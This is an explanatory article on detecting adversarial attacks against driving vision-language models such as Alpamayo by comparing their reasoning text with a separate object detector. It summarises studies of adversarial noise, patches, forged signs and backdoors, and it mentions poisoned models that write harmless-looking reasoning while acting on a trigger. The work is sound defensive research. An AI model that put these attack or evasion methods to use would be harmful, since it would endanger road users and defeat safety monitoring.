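# Checking what a driving model says against what an object detector sees: detecting adversarial inputs by consistency, and the limits of the method

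## What is compared with what, and why might a contradiction reveal an attack?

Several recent automated-driving systems use one large neural network that takes in camera images and produces a short text about the road and a driving decision. Engineers can check part of that text against the output of an object detector, a separate vision model that finds cars, people and signs in an image. If the text describes an empty lane but the detector finds a pedestrian in it, the contradiction may come from an adversarial input, meaning an image or scene that somebody altered on purpose to make a model err. A consistency check compares the text with the detector's output and raises an alarm when they contradict each other.

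Nobody appears to have published a test of this exact check on a driving model under attack. The case for it rests on an argument and results from similar checks, and the argument is only as good as the match between the two things being compared.

### What a driving model takes in and puts out

A driving vision-language model takes road images and text and answers in words about the scene or the right manoeuvre. One example is Dolphins, which answers questions about driving video and was among the research models attacked in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs the driving action, usually as a planned trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Reasoning text is the description, explanation or chain of thought that a driving model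 writes alongside its decision.

The running example here is Alpamayo, NVIDIA's open family of VLAs. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first member, since renamed Alpamayo 1. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, has 10 billion parameters and by default takes four frames from each of four cameras, spanning 0.4 seconds. It also takes a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, a command or navigation instruction. According to NVIDIA, the software shrinks each image from 1080 by 1920 pixels to 320 by 576 before the model processes it, leaving about one-eleventh of the pixels. A detector that runs on the full-size image therefore gets much more detail about a distant cyclist than the driving model does.

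The output comes in a fixed order. *Alpamayo-R1* writes the whole sequence as

$$[o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; \text{Reason},\; \tau]$$

where each part depends on the parts before it: images, then the car's motion history, then the reasoning text, then the trajectory $\tau$. The trajectory has 64 waypoints. In the current large version, which NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) documents, they run from 0.1 to 6.4 seconds ahead at steps of a tenth of a second, and each gives a position and an orientation.

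A separate component, the action expert, produces that trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it connects to the language part of the network, which keeps an internal record of everything it has processed, including the images, the motion history and the sentence it has just written. The action expert draws on this record at every layer while it turns random noise, step by step, into a trajectory. Information from the images can therefore reach the trajectory without passing through the words, so how closely the trajectory follows the words has to be tested empirically.

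The text is short by design. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. One of the texts reads, "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." For the training data, NVIDIA's labelling scheme allowed at most one decision about speed and one about steering, both from a closed list, along with only the factors that directly influenced the decision. Those factors could be other road users, traffic lights, signs, lane lines or the weather. The text should therefore not mention a parked van that has no bearing on the manoeuvre.

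This makes the two directions of comparison unequal. If the text mentions a pedestrian, the check can search the detector's boxes for one. If the detector reports a pedestrian and the text mentions none, that is an omission only if the pedestrian was relevant, so someone has to write a rule for relevance.

Grounding is how well the camera images support a statement in the reasoning text. A hallucination is a statement about an object or fact that is not in the scene, made without any attack. Yu and colleagues give the example "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane," when the vehicle was in the adjacent lane. A detector would probably return a box labelled "car", and a check that only matched nouns to labels would miss the error. Catching it would also require data on where the lanes are.

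Many driving models supply no text to check. In *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2026) sort models by how much language remains active once the car is driving. Some use language only in training. Others reason in internal numbers that are never decoded into words, and others use the language component only in hard scenes, which for one system, DualDriveVLA, means about 15% of scenarios. Models limit language because generating it is slow. Guo and Su put the deadline for a control loop at roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one text-generating pass on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000. This gap is not inevitable, since NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in its road tests, but a check of the model's words against the detector's boxes only works on frames for which the model writes text.

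How soon this will matter on public roads is uncertain. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview from August, describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-based teachers from which developers derive smaller models for the vehicle. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) later addressed how to fit reasoning models into a car, and by December NVIDIA (2026) was adapting a small driving model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, to humanoid robots and off-road vehicles. CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks* reports that the Swedish trucking company Einride plans to start in "shadow mode", with Alpamayo running beside the existing software without controlling the truck. A consistency check could run in the same mode and log contradictions without applying the brakes.

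### What an object detector reports

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a box (four numbers marking a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The engineer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and discards every detection that scores below it. A higher threshold removes more false boxes but also loses more real objects. A score of 0.9 does not mean the detector is right nine times in ten unless someone has calibrated the scores against real results.

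Most detectors choose labels from a fixed list. A detector may have no label for a mattress on the motorway and so not report it, although a VLA could well describe it. Similarly, a detector with a single class for traffic lights reports that a light is present but not its colour, so its output cannot confirm or contradict the sentence about the red light quoted above.

Engineers measure how well two boxes $A$ and $B$ coincide by intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

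$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, offset horizontally by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their score is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. A consistency check uses this score to determine whether two boxes refer to the same object.

Alpamayo 2 Super can draw boxes around the objects it mentions when it answers questions about a scene. NVIDIA reports an intersection over union of 0.71 against correct boxes on an internal test set, and suggests that automated checks could flag missing or inconsistent boxes. This is similar to the check discussed here, but the same network produces both the words and the boxes, so an input that corrupts the words may well corrupt the boxes too. The same input would not necessarily corrupt the output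 of a detector with its own weights and training.

### Adversarial inputs and the people who make them

The phrase "on purpose" in the definition of an adversarial input separates it from fog, glare and a dirty lens. Pixel noise is the form that researchers have studied longest: many small changes spread over the whole image, often too faint for a person to notice. Zhang and colleagues computed noise of this kind for driving models and applied one pattern to every frame of a sequence. In simplified notation, they looked for the noise $\delta$ that maximises

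$$\sum_{V}\sum_{t} \log p\,(y^{*} \mid V+\delta,\; t)$$

$y^{*}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, $V$ ranges over selected views of the scene, and $t$ ranges over different wordings of the same instruction. An effective $\delta$ makes the wrong answer likely from every angle and for every wording. To apply $\delta$ directly, the attacker needs access to the image data somewhere between the lens and the model.

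An adversarial patch avoids that requirement. It is a printed or pasted pattern, such as a sticker on a sign or a poster on the back of a lorry, that covers only one area of the scene and makes a model err. The pattern can be garish, since it only has to pass for graffiti or advertising, but it must keep working as the car approaches and the angle and light change.

Misleading text in the scene is an even cruder attack. A driving model reads signs and acts on them. *Drive the Thoughts* includes a text that recommends a right turn "because the one-way sign directs traffic to the right". That sign was real, but a forged sign or placard could influence the decision in the same way, and its maker would not need to know the network's weights. An ordinary object detector cannot read, so it returns at most a box around the sign.

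A backdoor attack begins earlier, when the attacker slips doctored examples into the training data. The model then behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, which could be an unremarkable object at the roadside. Yu and colleagues cite work by Severi and others in which poisoned language models acted on a backdoor while writing harmless-looking reasoning. If a driving model's reasoning is harmless and accurate, comparing it with the detector's output won't reveal a contradiction.

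Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each pixel shifts the probability of the wrong answer. A black-box attacker lacks these and has to observe how the model responds, or build the attack against another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Alpamayo's weights are free to download, so anybody can mount a white-box attack on the published versions, but the same person would probably depend on transfer to attack a manufacturer's private descendant of Alpamayo. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence as well as of the model.

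Two rates describe how well a check performs. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Either rate is of very little use without the other, because a check that flagged every frame would have a perfect true positive rate and still be worthless.

### The argument for the check

The reasoning behind the check has three steps:

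1. An attack tuned to one model need not fool a differently built one.
2. The driving model and the object detector describe the same scene.
3. When the two descriptions contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and an attack is one of the possible reasons.

The formula for pixel noise makes the opening premise plausible because it contains only the driving model's probabilities, so nothing in the search for $\delta$ pushes the detector's boxes to vanish or move. They may do so anyway, because two networks trained on similar pictures can share weaknesses. The premise is only that the noise need not affect the detector, so how far it supports the argument depends on how often attacks transfer between the two models. Zhang and colleagues find a weaker effect for black-box attackers (a score reduction of at most 7.49%, against 16.97% for white-box ones), but they tested only vision-language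 models, so the figures don't show what the same noise does to a detector. An adaptive attacker can also add a second term to the formula that rewards noise for changing the detector's output to match the false text.

Misleading text supports the premise for a different reason. The two models diverge because the driving model can read and the object detector cannot, not because of tuning. Whether this produces a contradiction depends on what the driving model writes. For example, "Stop because the sign says stop" is consistent with a box around a sign.

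An engineer has to make sure that both models describe the same scene. The reasoning text draws on several cameras and several moments. A detector that runs on a single frame from the front camera will have no box for a cyclist who appears only in the left-hand view, and a careless check would count that as a contradiction. The two outputs also need a common vocabulary. "Pedestrian ahead" translates into a labelled box in roughly the middle of the image, but "yield" and "wait for a gap" don't correspond to any box, so the detector provides no evidence for or against them.

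Given those conditions, "there is a pedestrian in the lane" and "there is no pedestrian in the lane" cannot both be true, but the contradiction does not show which is false. The detector is simpler and more familiar than the driving model, but it is also a neural network that attackers can target. If a patch hid a pedestrian from the detector while the driving model still described him correctly, the check would raise the same alarm as it would for an attack on the driving model. A system that then relied on the detector would use the corrupted output. Determining which output is false requires another source of evidence, such as a laser scanner or a second detector of a different design. Agreement does not show that both outputs are correct either, because the check raises no alarm when both models miss the same pedestrian.

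A contradiction also does not show that there was an attack. Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs with no attacker involved, and 43 of the texts relied on something that the images did not support. They chose their scenes for variety, so this share does not carry over to ordinary driving, and many of the errors concerned lanes or gaps that an object detector would never have contradicted. Still, unsupported text occurs without an attack often enough that a check must allow for it.

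How much a flag should raise suspicion of an attack depends on the ratio between the rate at which the check flags attacked inputs and the rate at which it flags clean ones. Suppose these rates are 90% and 5%, which are invented and optimistic figures. A flag then multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. If the odds were 1 to 10,000 before the flag, they are about 1 to 556 after it, and an ordinary mistake by one of the two models is still a far more likely explanation.

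## How would such a check work, step by step?

A consistency check first extracts claims from the driving model's reasoning text and converts them and the detector's boxes into records that a program can compare. It then looks for each claimed object in the detector's output, and for detected objects that the text should have mentioned but didn't. Each contradiction adds to a score, and the check raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, usually over several frames.

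Most of these steps already exist in software that removes hallucinations from image descriptions. *Hallucination Elimination and Semantic Enhancement Framework for Vision-Language Models in Traffic Scenarios* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, December 2024) presents HCOENet, which corrects descriptions of road scenes. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) presents SSAV, which checks each object mentioned in a description of an everyday photograph against an object detector. Both groups set out to correct ordinary mistakes and neither tested an attack, so their results don't show how well the steps would work against one.

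### Extracting the claims

The Alpamayo text about slowing down for a red light ahead contains an object (a traffic light), its state (red), a position (ahead) and a manoeuvre (slow down). Other texts also include attributes, such as "parked" or "oncoming". The check needs each of these as a separate entry.

The simplest extractor is a dictionary of phrases. Yu and colleagues built one with 200 phrases to extract manoeuvres from Alpamayo's texts and compare them with the trajectory. Exact matching on the resulting labels caught only 9 of 26 inconsistent pairs, although their program's trajectory labelling may explain some of the misses. A grammar parser handles free wording better. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study outside driving, used the parser spaCy to extract objects, actions,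 time references and spatial relations from reasoning steps. On 200 annotated steps, it reached 91% precision and 84% recall, so about one reference in six was never compared with the image.

HCOENet splits the description into sentences with spaCy, then uses a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to list the objects in each. The prompt instructs the model to leave out adjectives and verbs, so "a red traffic light" becomes "traffic light" and a wrong colour isn't detected. A driving check must include the colour, because whether the car should stop depends on it. Fan and colleagues leave attributes and relations to future work.

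A denial such as "the road is clear" needs separate treatment because it names no object that a program could search for. The extractor has to recognise such phrases and turn each into a negative claim, for example "no road user or obstacle in the car's path", which any relevant box would contradict.

### Finding the claimed object

With a fixed-list detector, the check uses a table of synonyms to translate the driving model's wording into the detector's labels, so "lorry" and "semi" both become "truck". Some words correspond to a combination of boxes, such as a cyclist who appears as a "person" box overlapping a "bicycle" box. Others, such as "debris", may have no matching label, and the check should record those claims as untestable rather than as contradictions, because the detector couldn't report the object even if it were there.

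An open-vocabulary detector avoids the table. It takes a phrase as a query and returns the boxes that fit the phrase best, each with a score, so the check can simply ask for "debris". Its weakness is that the score depends on the wording of the query, and a patch of background texture can score well by accident. Ren and colleagues deal with this by asking four times. For a claimed object $c$ they send the detector "$c$", "a photo of $c$", "an image containing $c$" and "$c$ in the scene", and keep the best box for each. The average of the four best scores is the semantic support, $S_{\text{sem}}$. They then test whether the four boxes mark the same thing. Two boxes count as linked if their intersection over union is at least 0.5, and the largest linked group gives the spatial support:

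$$S_{\text{spa}} = \rho \cdot u \cdot \bar{d}, \qquad S = \sqrt{S_{\text{sem}} \cdot S_{\text{spa}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the four queries whose boxes belong to the group, and $u$ is the average overlap between boxes in the group (set to 1/4 if the group has only one box). The term $\bar{d}$ ranges from 0.5 to 1 and measures how clearly each best box beat the second-best.

As an invented example, suppose the best scores average 0.55 and $\bar{d}$ is 0.7. If three of the four boxes form a group with an average overlap of 0.8, the spatial support is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the final score is about 0.48. If all four boxes land in different places, the spatial support drops to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.04 and the final score to about 0.16, although the detector's confidence is unchanged.

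Traffic is an awkward setting for this method because, as Ren and colleagues note, the queries can find different real objects when objects are small, hidden or repeated. On a street with ten parked cars, four queries for "car" might each find a different real car and still get a low score. Repeating the query makes more sense for a claim about something rare in the scene, such as a fallen branch, than for the most common objects on the road.

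HCOENet instead verifies an object by querying two vision-language models about whether it is in the image, and queries a third if their answers differ. These are roughly the same kind of model as the driving model, so the check may be less independent than one that uses a detector. HCOENet does use a detector, Grounding DINO, but only to find objects missing from the description.

### Matching by position and lane

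Reasoning text gives no coordinates, so the check has to translate words such as "ahead" and "on the left" into regions of the image. It can then confirm "pedestrian ahead" only if the detector finds a pedestrian in the matching region. Three vertical strips are an obvious first choice of regions, but they fail on bends, where the car ahead in the same lane appears off to one side.

Measuring position relative to lanes solves this, provided the lane locations are known. Yu and colleagues had the same problem with trajectories. One ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading but was really a small move to the left within a lane that curved right. They corrected for this with a detailed map of lane centre lines. A consistency check could similarly project the bottom edge of each box onto the road surface and assign the object to the nearest lane. It would then detect when a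 supposed "lead vehicle" is really in the next lane. The check would depend on an accurate map and the car's estimate of its own position, or on a lane-finding model that can also make errors.

### Undetected claims and omissions

The text and the detector's output can differ in two ways. An undetected claim is an object in the text with no matching detector box, such as a pedestrian given as the reason to stop. An omission is a detected object that the text doesn't mention. When Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) prepared training data for a driving model in *Commit2Drive*, they used an automatic reviewer to check each sentence about the scene for invented or omitted objects.

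When the driving model mentions an object the detector did not find, the claim may be false or the detector may have missed the object. Existing judges of text about images handle this in opposite ways. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) instructs its judge to treat anything not clearly visible as absent. *VL-GenRM* (2025) tells its judge that the list of detected objects may be incomplete and that a plausible claim can stand without a matching box. As an alarm, the strict rule would flag every mention of a distant pedestrian the detector missed, while the lenient rule would let an attacker insert any object that is plausible on a road. A compromise is to count a missing box heavily when the claimed object should be large and near, where detectors rarely fail, and lightly when it should be small or far away.

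Omissions need a relevance rule, since Alpamayo's texts are short by design and a check that demanded a mention of every parked car would never be quiet. (HCOENet has no such rule. It adds a sentence for every traffic-related object that its detector finds with a score of at least 0.35, which suits a full description of a scene.)

Distance is the simplest test of relevance. A car at speed $v$ that reacts after time $t$ and brakes at rate $a$ needs

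$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, that comes to about 23 metres. A pedestrian in the lane at 20 metres plainly matters, and one at 150 metres can wait for a later frame.

The check could also test whether an object the driving model leaves out is in the car's path. As a baseline for their own monitor, Yu and colleagues drew the region that the car could reach in the next two seconds and raised an alarm whenever another road user was inside it. The alarm went off for 33 of 91 safe trajectories. Other road users are inside that region all the time in ordinary traffic, so being in it cannot by itself make an omission suspicious. If the check takes the path from the driving model's planned trajectory, an attack that bends the trajectory also shifts the region being checked, and a pedestrian in the original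 lane may fall outside it. A path drawn from the map and the car's current motion does not have this problem.

A better rule would flag an omission only when the omitted object conflicts with the stated manoeuvre. For example, failing to mention a pedestrian in front of the car is harmless if the text announces a stop for a red light, but dangerous if it says "keep speed". *Commit2Drive* contains a rule of this type, although not for detecting attacks. It forbids the driving model from deciding to keep speed or accelerate when the stop line of a red light or stop sign is within reach. In that system the facts about the scene come from the driving model's own detection components, so an independent check would need to get them from a separate detector.

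### Scoring a frame and pooling several

Let each contradiction $k$ have a detector confidence $c_k$ and a weight $w_k$ for its importance. The simplest score for a frame is the sum:

$$S_{\text{frame}} = \sum_k w_k\, c_k$$

The numbers in this example are invented. The reasoning text is "the road is clear, the light is green". The detector, which must have separate labels for red and green lights, reports a pedestrian in the car's path with confidence 0.91 and a red light with confidence 0.78. The engineer has set a weight of 1.0 for a road user in the path, a weight of 0.8 for a light of the wrong colour, and an alarm threshold of 0.7.

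| Claim in the text | Detector's report | Weight × confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is clear | Pedestrian in path, 0.91 | 1.0 × 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The light is green | Red light, 0.78 | 0.8 × 0.78 | 0.62 |
| **Total** | | | **1.53** |

The total is more than twice the threshold, so the check raises an alarm. The pedestrian alone would still trigger the alarm, but the red light alone would not, since 0.62 is below 0.7. With these settings, a misreported light triggers the alarm by itself only if the detector's confidence exceeds 0.875. An engineer who wants an alarm whenever a red light is read as green needs a larger weight or a separate threshold for lights.

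Adding up contradictions can also cause false alarms. Five omitted parked cars, each with a weight of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.9, contribute a total of 0.9, which is enough to raise an alarm. The relevance rule should remove most such cases. Taking the largest contribution instead of the sum would remove the rest, but it would also ignore several weak signs that point the same way.

The formula does not cover claims about objects the detector missed, because without a box there is no confidence score. One option is to query an open-vocabulary detector for the claimed object and use one minus its best score. If the best match for "pedestrian" scores 0.12, the contradiction gets 0.88. However, a low score is evidence that no pedestrian is there only if the detector would have scored a real one highly at that distance and in that light.

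Detectors lose and recover objects from one frame to the next, so a single frame is a poor basis for an alarm. The check can instead require a contradiction in, say, three of the last five frames. It first has to link the boxes across frames, usually by their overlap, so that the three contradictions involve the same pedestrian and not three unrelated false boxes. At ten frames a second, waiting for the third contradiction delays the alarm by at least 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. This rule filters out flicker but not persistent errors. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian on a bus advertisement for a real one, it will probably do so in all five frames.

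### Claims that boxes cannot test

Much of what a driving model writes concerns things that do not have a box.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Can an object detector supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is ahead | A "pedestrian" box in the right region | Yes |
| The light is red | The colour, and which light governs this lane | Partly: colour labels needed, plus a map |
| The lead vehicle is in our lane | A "car" box and the lane geometry | Partly |
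| The car ahead is slower than ours | The same car in several frames | Not from one frame |
| The cyclist is about to turn | A prediction of behaviour | No |
| We have right of way | Signs, markings, order of arrival, traffic law | No |

Relative speed is the borderline case. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the evidence needed to tell whether an object is moving as several observations of the same object at different times. Yu and colleagues likewise rejected claims about a "slower" vehicle ahead when the images left the relative motion unclear. A detector can help a little if it has several frames. The height of a box is inversely proportional to the object's distance, so if the box around a car grows from 40 to 44 pixels in 0.4 seconds, our car would reach it in about 4 seconds at the current closing speed. But an error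 of two pixels in either box could roughly double that estimate or cut it by about a third.

A check therefore needs a third verdict besides "supported" and "contradicted". *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness* labels a reasoning step "unverifiable" when its detector, tracker and action recogniser can neither confirm nor refute it. This happened for 14.2% of steps on average, most often because the claim was abstract (42% of these cases) or the object was hidden (31%). The driving labels in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) include "unclear" for similar reasons, such as an object outside every camera's view or a vehicle whose lane is unclear even in the telephoto image. The same labelling rules separate false descriptions from true ones that lead to the wrong action. For example, "Keep speed, the light is green" is wrong if the light is green but the car ahead is braking hard. A check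 against an object detector would confirm the green light and pass the statement unless the omission rule caught the braking car.

The untestable claims are also the ones that driving models get wrong most often. In the Alpamayo sample that Yu and colleagues examined, 40 of 52 texts about following another vehicle were reliable, meaning grounded, safe and coherent, compared with 16 of 42 about lane changes and 3 of 8 about yielding. Bounding boxes give a good deal of information about a vehicle ahead, but very little about whether a gap is large enough or who has to give way.

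### What the precedents achieved

Both precedents report results on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The rest are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from a list of common objects ("popular"), or from objects that tend to appear alongside the ones in the image ("adversarial", which here doesn't refer to attacks). Performance is usually measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes").

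Fan and colleagues ran the questions on images from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. HCOENet raised the F1 of two 2024 models, Mini-InternVL-4B by 12.58 points with random sampling (from 68.88% to 81.46%) and mPLUG-Owl3 by 4.28 points with popular sampling (from 73.37% to 77.65%). These are the headline figures, but mPLUG-Owl3 gained only 0.62 points with random sampling.

HCOENet helped Mini-InternVL-4B mainly by adding objects that the model had left out, rather than by catching false claims. Recall rose from 54.89% to 77.70%, while precision fell from 92.43% to 85.61%. The cross-checking step alone, tested on a third model, raised precision from 59.77% to 64.35% but lost some recall. The choice of detector also mattered. When Fan and colleagues looked for omitted objects with YOLOv11, a standard detector, F1 was 69.02%, lower than the 71.53% they got with no detector at all.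 Grounding DINO, guided by a separate tagging model, raised it to 73.39%. A poorly chosen detector can therefore add more errors than it finds, and each added error could cause a false alarm in a consistency check.

SSAV is closer to the check discussed here because a separate detector judges the claims. With the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the share of sentences containing an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects at random cut it only to 43.4%, so most of the reduction came from the detector's evidence. The full method also rejected some correct claims. It rejected 464 claims from descriptions that contained 373 hallucinated ones and 38 whose category was ambiguous, so at least 53 of the rejected claims were correct. This is a small loss when correcting a caption, but a driving check that doubted correct claims at a similar rate would raise false alarms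 within minutes.

Some recent methods look for hallucinations in the first model's internal signals instead of using a second model. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each object mention from the model's attention to the image and to other parts of its input. It reports an AUROC of 0.927 to 0.939, which is the probability that a hallucinated mention gets a higher risk score than a genuine one. SSAV's AUROC, on different data, is 0.846. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) also uses internal signals. It shows that accuracy is a bad measure for any of these methods, because a classifier that accepted every object mention would be right more than 84% of the time. Internal signals may well catch ordinary errors better than a detector does, but during an attack they come from the network that the attacker has manipulated.

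### The time available

Yu and colleagues queried Alpamayo ten times a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per plan. HCOENet takes about 22 seconds per image. Llama's extraction and rewriting account for 54% of that time, and the two main yes-or-no models take 2.18 and 2.27 seconds. An alarm does not need the rewriting, but each yes-or-no model alone takes more than 20 times the 100 milliseconds available.

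SSAV is much faster, at 0.37 seconds per image on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. The test covered 1,569 claims and 6,276 detector queries over 500 images, so each query took about 30 milliseconds and each claim, with its four queries, about 120. Checking even one claim would therefore overrun a 100-millisecond slot on that hardware. A single query per claim would fit, and on one of the harder question sets it kept more than half of the benefit. Accuracy on that set was 77.73% without the detector, 80.20% with one query and 81.97% with the full method.

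A fixed-list detector needs only the image, so it can run while the driving model is still generating its text. Once the text is ready, only extraction and matching remain. An open-vocabulary detector can't start until the check has extracted the objects to look for from the text. It might make sense to run the fixed-list detector on every frame and use the open-vocabulary one only for claims that the fixed list can't cover.

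The driving model may be slower than the detector. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) measured about 4 seconds for a single trajectory on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer from NVIDIA, while NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds from its road tests. With a delay of seconds, the text describes a scene that is already out of date. The check must therefore compare the text with the detector's boxes from the same frames that the driving model received. If it used the newest frame, it would count a pedestrian who had since stepped off the kerb as an omission.

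## Which attacks would make the model and the detector disagree?

An attack can fool the driving model, the object detector or both, but the consistency check detects only disagreement between them. The table shows the four resulting cases for a scene in which a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car.

| The attack fools | Driving model's text | Detector's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the driving model | "The road is clear" | Pedestrian in the path | Alarm |
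| Only the detector | "Stop for the pedestrian" | Nothing in the path | Alarm |
| Both, in different ways | "The road is clear" | Truck in the path | Alarm |
| Both, in the same way | "The road is clear" | Nothing in the path | No alarm |

The table applies only to attacks that change a claim in the text about something the detector has a label for. An attack that changes the trajectory but leaves the text accurate produces no contradiction, and neither does one that corrupts a claim about right of way, which the detector has no label for. The studies of attacks on driving models measured only those models, not a separate detector, so for each attack we can judge only whether it changed the text in a way that a working detector could have contradicted.

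### Omitted objects

The best evidence on this comes from *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026). It tested adversarial patches on three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene, the car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across, and the patch fills an advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drives at 85 km/h next to a concrete barrier, and the patch covers a roadside billboard.

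An attack counted as successful in a frame if the model recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted, either accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning right towards the barrier. The models did so in 68.4% to 73.1% of frames at the crossing and 75.6% to 81.7% on the highway. Without a patch, they recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames.

Fernandez and colleagues also searched the models' scene descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "person". They call the result a detection rate, but it is a keyword count on the driving model's own text. That makes it more useful here, because it shows how often the text left out the one object that mattered:

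| Model | No pedestrian word, clean frames | No pedestrian word, patched frames | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 7.7% | 78.8% | 10.2 |
| OmniDrive | 10.3% | 65.2% | 6.3 |
| LeapVAD | 5.4% | 51.8% | 9.6 |

Suppose a perfect detector had found the pedestrian in every frame and the check had flagged every omission. The middle columns would be the check's false positive and true positive rates in this scene, and a flag would multiply the odds of an attack by roughly 6 to 10. A real detector would do worse, since it would miss some pedestrians and the patch would be in its view too. The false positive rates also apply only to scenes with a pedestrian, so they don't show how often the check would raise a flag on an ordinary street.

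In one respect, the figures may understate what a check could catch. A plain keyword search counts "no pedestrian ahead" as a mention of a pedestrian, whereas a check that handles denials would treat it as a false claim. Fernandez and colleagues report that Dolphins wrote fluent descriptions like "The road ahead is clear", which is such a denial. They report that the other two models produced invented spatial layouts (OmniDrive) and plausible but incorrect reasoning (LeapVAD), but these descriptions are too general to show whether a detector could have refuted the text.

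The check would be less useful in the highway scene. Mentions of the barrier fell from 87.4–91.2% of frames to 47.9–58.3%, so omissions were common there as well, but a detector trained on road users and signs may have no label for a concrete barrier. The attacker's target wording, a right turn "to exit the highway", implies that there is an exit, which one could refute with a map but not with boxes around cars.

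Some of the unsafe advice came with a mention of the hazard. LeapVAD's text included a pedestrian word in 48.2% of patched frames and recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. These total 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames. On the highway, the same arithmetic gives a minimum of 27% for Dolphins and about 34% for the other two models. Some of these mentions may have been statements that the hazard was absent, which the check could contradict. The remaining frames had no omission to flag, so only a rule comparing the object with the recommended manoeuvre would have caught them.

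The model also stayed wrong for most of the approach. The longest unbroken run of frames in which the attack succeeded averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, taken half a second apart, or about three seconds. At the stated speeds and viewing distances, the car passes either patch in roughly three and a half seconds. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that smoothing the model's output over three to five frames would not stop the attack. This persistence would help a consistency check, because the same contradiction would recur often enough to satisfy a rule that requires it in three of the last five frames, for example.

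### Invented objects

A model can also make the opposite error and report something that isn't there. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to make models report a non-existent stop sign. They took 992 images without stop signs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and added a patch covering about 1% of each image. They asked 12 general-purpose models to describe the object most likely to affect the car's next decision.

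No model's answer matched the target without a patch. With one, the success rate ranged from 10.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-max to 40.3% for GPT-4o, as judged by another language model. All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025. Guo and colleagues left out specialised driving models such as Dolphins because they considered these models too closely fitted to narrow settings. The rates may therefore not carry over to a model like Alpamayo.

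The corrupted text in this study claimed there was a stop sign, which a detector could contradict. "Stop sign" is a standard label in many detectors, and a sign that affects the car's next decision should usually be near enough to detect. The check would search for a stop sign box, find none and record an undetected claim.

However, whether the check catches this attack depends on how it scores that claim. The lenient rule can accept a plausible claim without a matching box, so it would miss the attack, because a stop sign is plausible on a road. The strict rule would catch the attack but would also flag every real sign that the detector misses.

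The choice of detector may matter too. Guo and colleagues optimised the patch so that image encoders would respond to the scene as they would to a picture of a stop sign. An open-vocabulary detector that uses a similar encoder to match images to phrases might therefore also detect a stop sign. They did not run a detector, so this is a guess.

An invented stop sign also poses a different danger from a missing pedestrian, because it makes the car brake for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. A safety system that brakes at every alarm would give the attacker the same result.

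### Wrong states and bare commands

A third kind of corrupted text describes the right object in the wrong state. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called CAD that needs no access to the target model. The paper's opening illustration shows a driving model that mistakes a red light for green and crashes. A comparison with a detector would reveal this error only if the detector has separate labels for red and green lights.

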